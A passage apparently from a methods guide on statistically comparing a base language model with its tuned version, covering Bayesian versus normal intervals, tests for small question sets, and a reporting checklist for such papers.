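The Bayesian intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage, but the main simulations necessarily favoured them because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same prior that the method assumes. Under that condition, a correctly computed Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Their additional tests with other priors and with fixed accuracies are therefore more informative. With fixed accuracies, the Bayesian and normal intervals for pairs had similar coverage when the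 two models were equally accurate, and the Bayesian intervals had better coverage when the models' accuracies differed. For single models, a mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples.

Later work hasn't settled how many questions the normal approximation needs to be safe. Wang treats it as usable above 100 questions and doesn't discuss these simulations. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold because it depends on the data, but they agree that normal intervals work well with thousands of questions. For yes-or-no results, a researcher can avoid the dispute by using exact McNemar for the p-value and the Bayesian method for the interval. For other scores on a few dozen questions, a sign-flip test is safer than a normal or bootstrap interval, and the paper should show the difference on each question.

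### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares a base model with its tuned sibling should report:

- the exact checkpoints, and every training stage between them
- both prompts in full, with any chat template, system prompt, worked examples or prefill
- the rule for matched decoding, and the temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit, stop rule and numeric format for each model
- the rule for valid answers, and each model's valid mass
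- the rule for grouping answers, and its error rate for each model in a blind check by people
- the number of questions, how the researcher chose them and which ones are related
- the number of draws per question, and the number of valid ones for each model
- the average difference with its interval, and for yes-or-no results all four counts (both models, only the base, only its sibling, neither)
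- the test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, and the correction for all the metrics tried
- the planned sample size, and any interim looks at the results
- the number of pairs and model families behind any general claim about tuning
- a public file with the replies, or at least the scores for each question
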